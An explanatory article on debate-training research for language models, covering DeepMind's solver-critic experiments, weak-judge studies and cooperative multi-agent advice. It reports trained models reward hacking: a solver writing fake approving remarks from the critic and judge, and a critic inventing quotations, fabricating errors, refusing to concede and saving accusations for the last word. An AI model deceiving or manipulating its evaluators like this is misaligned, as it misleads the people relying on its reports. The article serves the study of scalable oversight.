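When trained without a critic, Alice learned to write remarks as if they came from Bob or the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top one whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters.

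Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 was always the next one typed. The right answer is 704, since the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type it at any point afterwards. In her solution, Alice wrote a passage in which Bob checked her steps and found no flaws, and another in which the judge found the logic clean. She avoided a serious challenge by raising easy ones and answering them herself, and the real judge then accepted her answer.

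This behaviour didn't develop when Alice faced a real critic, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps that she had skipped, which often convinced the judge. He also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won him a few votes but seldom a majority.

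Bob's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded, because conceding lowered his reward. A different prompt without this instruction led to the same behaviour. A rule that debaters must answer or concede might fail in the same way if it appears only in their instructions and breaking it carries no penalty.

In the basic format, Alice can't reply to Bob, so the judge has to test his objections without her help. In one debate, she correctly found that x must be 64 or 1/4 and explained why a special case, x = 1, didn't work. Bob said that the way she handled the special case contradicted her method. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected his objection. A judge who couldn't do the algebra would have been unable to check Bob's claim.

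A critic can be right and still fail to persuade the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train Bob. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

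The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. At first she did so, though she sometimes revealed the deception by mentioning the instruction. Training then brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak, perhaps because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. But when they told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training.

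### Why did the critic need a word limit?

Bob's critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early tests without a limit, they grew much longer, and Bob soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed during these tests. They attribute Bob's advantage to speaking second, because he can fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write one that will survive whatever he says.

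The limit applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to Alice's solutions or to either debater's private reasoning. Bob lost reward in proportion to how far he went over it. At 150 words he used more bold type and emphatic language, and he occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy held steady. The main comparison had only one run at each limit, and training went similarly in all of them, so it doesn't show which limit is best.

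The limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect trained debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them, and want to find restraints that leave more room for explanation.

How much Bob's conduct matters depends on the purpose of the debate. DeepMind uses the debate only to train Alice, and the developers keep her first solution and discard the rest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore don't mind if Bob lies, as long as Alice's solutions improve. Bob's lies are more worrying when someone uses a debate to check a particular answer, because a dishonest critique could decide the verdict.

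### When does a rebuttal help?

A longer version of the DeepMind protocol let Alice reply once to Bob's critique. The judge still considered only whether her original answer was correct, so she could defend that answer but not switch to a new one.

With the standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a critique helped, and adding a rebuttal helped further. With both, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was under the standard judge with a critique alone. The weakened judge still made more mistakes than the standard one, but its reliability declined at a similar rate during training.

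Bob's behaviour may explain the difference. Against the weakened judge, he made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Without a rebuttal, she couldn't point out that she had never written the words he quoted. When she had a rebuttal, she used it for corrections, but she also wrote in capitals and made accusations against Bob. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal.

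*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports an experiment from May 2026 in which rebuttals had no measurable effect. A strong model solved programming or logic problems. A critic then chose whether to agree or disagree with each solution, so it never had to defend a position it thought was false. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the solver argues for its solution unopposed, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

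The table also shows how often the judge did its own checking, based on a review of cases it decided correctly.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
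| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. The change in the first row is sensitive to the wording of the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

According to the researchers, success requires a critic that is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and a judge that treats the critic's statements as claims to check. The last two judges tended to summarise the statements instead of checking them. A judge like this may notice that a debater has replied to a challenge without noticing that the reply is wrong. This explanation remains a hypothesis because there were only five pairings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal put more emphasis on the judge's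 ability in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a version of the work updated in June 2026 with mathematics problems. They found that debate helped only when the judge's ability was above a certain threshold.

In the three successful pairings, removing every speech after the critic's opening left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. For the two unsuccessful judges, the reviewers found more checking in full debates than in debates with only an opening (31% against 16% for gpt-oss, and 53% against 25% for Qwen), but the judges' scores didn't improve.

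DeepMind's results and the May experiment's don't necessarily conflict. The May critics hadn't been trained to win debates, and they mostly erred by missing wrong solutions, so there were few false accusations for a rebuttal to correct. DeepMind's critic had learned to bluff. A right of reply may therefore matter most after training has taught debaters to exploit the lack of one, in which case tests on untrained models would underestimate its importance. The May researchers make a similar reservation, since they measured only how rebuttals affected verdicts, not their value in training.

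### A critic who waits until the end

Another team's training experiment, which Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent work with a similar design, shows how a critic can exploit the last word. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge in some runs was a much weaker Llama model. In the longer version, the solver proposed an answer to a mathematics problem, the critic commented, the solver replied, and the critic spoke last.

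The solver's accuracy rose during training, as the team had hoped, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotional language. In the longer version, it first said that the solution looked right and then, in its final turn, insisted that it was wrong, when the solver could no longer reply. Holding back an objection in this way is a different kind of evasion from that in the earlier examples, where debaters ignored a challenge.

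The team blamed the critic having the last word and a reward that always favoured rejection. It suggested having both debaters write their final statements simultaneously, or penalising the critic when the solver exposes a baseless objection. Simultaneous final statements would stop the critic from tailoring its last attack to the solver's last reply, but they could still contain a new accusation that goes unanswered. The debate researcher's proposal to bar objections that a debater could have raised sooner would address late accusations more directly, though it could also stop the critic from raising a genuine flaw that it noticed late.

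Speaking last can't be the whole explanation. Bob also spoke last in DeepMind's basic format, and the judge remained reliable for much longer when his critiques had a word limit. Another difference, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that the Qwen model could already solve most of the other team's problems, which they think led that team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. The two experiments also used different judges, prompts and training methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one rule.

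### Has anyone tested a rule about answering?

None of these studies changes only which challenges a debater must answer. The training experiments add or remove whole turns, which changes whether Alice can reply, but also how much the judge reads and who speaks last. In the version with a rebuttal, Alice is told to argue against Bob's critique, but she chooses which of his points to address. The researchers measured how accurate her solutions and the judge's verdicts were, but not what share of Bob's objections she answered.

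The other experiments have similar gaps. Carro and colleagues counted wins, so their results don't distinguish second speakers who refuted an argument from those who won by changing the subject. PERSUASIO used the same loose rules for replies in every debate. Guan and Hou limited each round to one claim, but their debaters settled into uninformative play.

Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, although their models cooperate and have no judge to persuade. Four copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, over five rounds. In the new version, each copy also writes separate advice to each of the others before they revise. The advice must address the recipient's own reasoning, and can support, rebut or refine it, or ask a question about it.

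Extra writing could improve the answers regardless of whom it addressed, so the researchers included two controls with the same number of additional calls to the model. The copies wrote general notes about the group's answers in one control, and each criticised its own work in the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the last round.

| Version | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Common misconceptions |
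|---|---|---|---|
| Shared answers only | 29.8 | 54.1 | 77.9 |
| With general notes | 31.5 | 56.4 | 77.1 |
| With self-criticism | 33.3 | 54.6 | 75.2 |
| With advice to each copy | 35.4 | 58.0 | 79.3 |

Advice about a particular copy's reasoning helped more than the same number of calls used in other ways. It also made the revisions more selective. On the mathematics problems, when the copies only shared answers, a right copy was more likely to switch to a wrong answer than a wrong copy was to correct itself. With the advice, a wrong copy was about twice as likely to correct itself as a right copy was to go wrong. The researchers treat the comparison as supporting evidence, not proof, because the versions began with different initial answers.

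These results favour making debaters address a specific part of the other side's reasoning. They don't show what happens if the other side then has to answer, because Bao and colleagues let each copy ignore any advice it received. The copies also had no incentive to ignore advice, unlike a debater defending a false claim.

A direct test would keep the models, judge, questions, speaking order and word limits the same, and change only whether a debater may leave the latest challenge unanswered. Researchers would need to train the debaters under each rule, since untrained ones may not look for ways around it. They would also need to record which challenges were answered and report results separately for honest and dishonest debaters. Otherwise, a rule that made dishonest debaters answer more challenges could look successful even if it also made honest debaters waste their turns on trivial questions.
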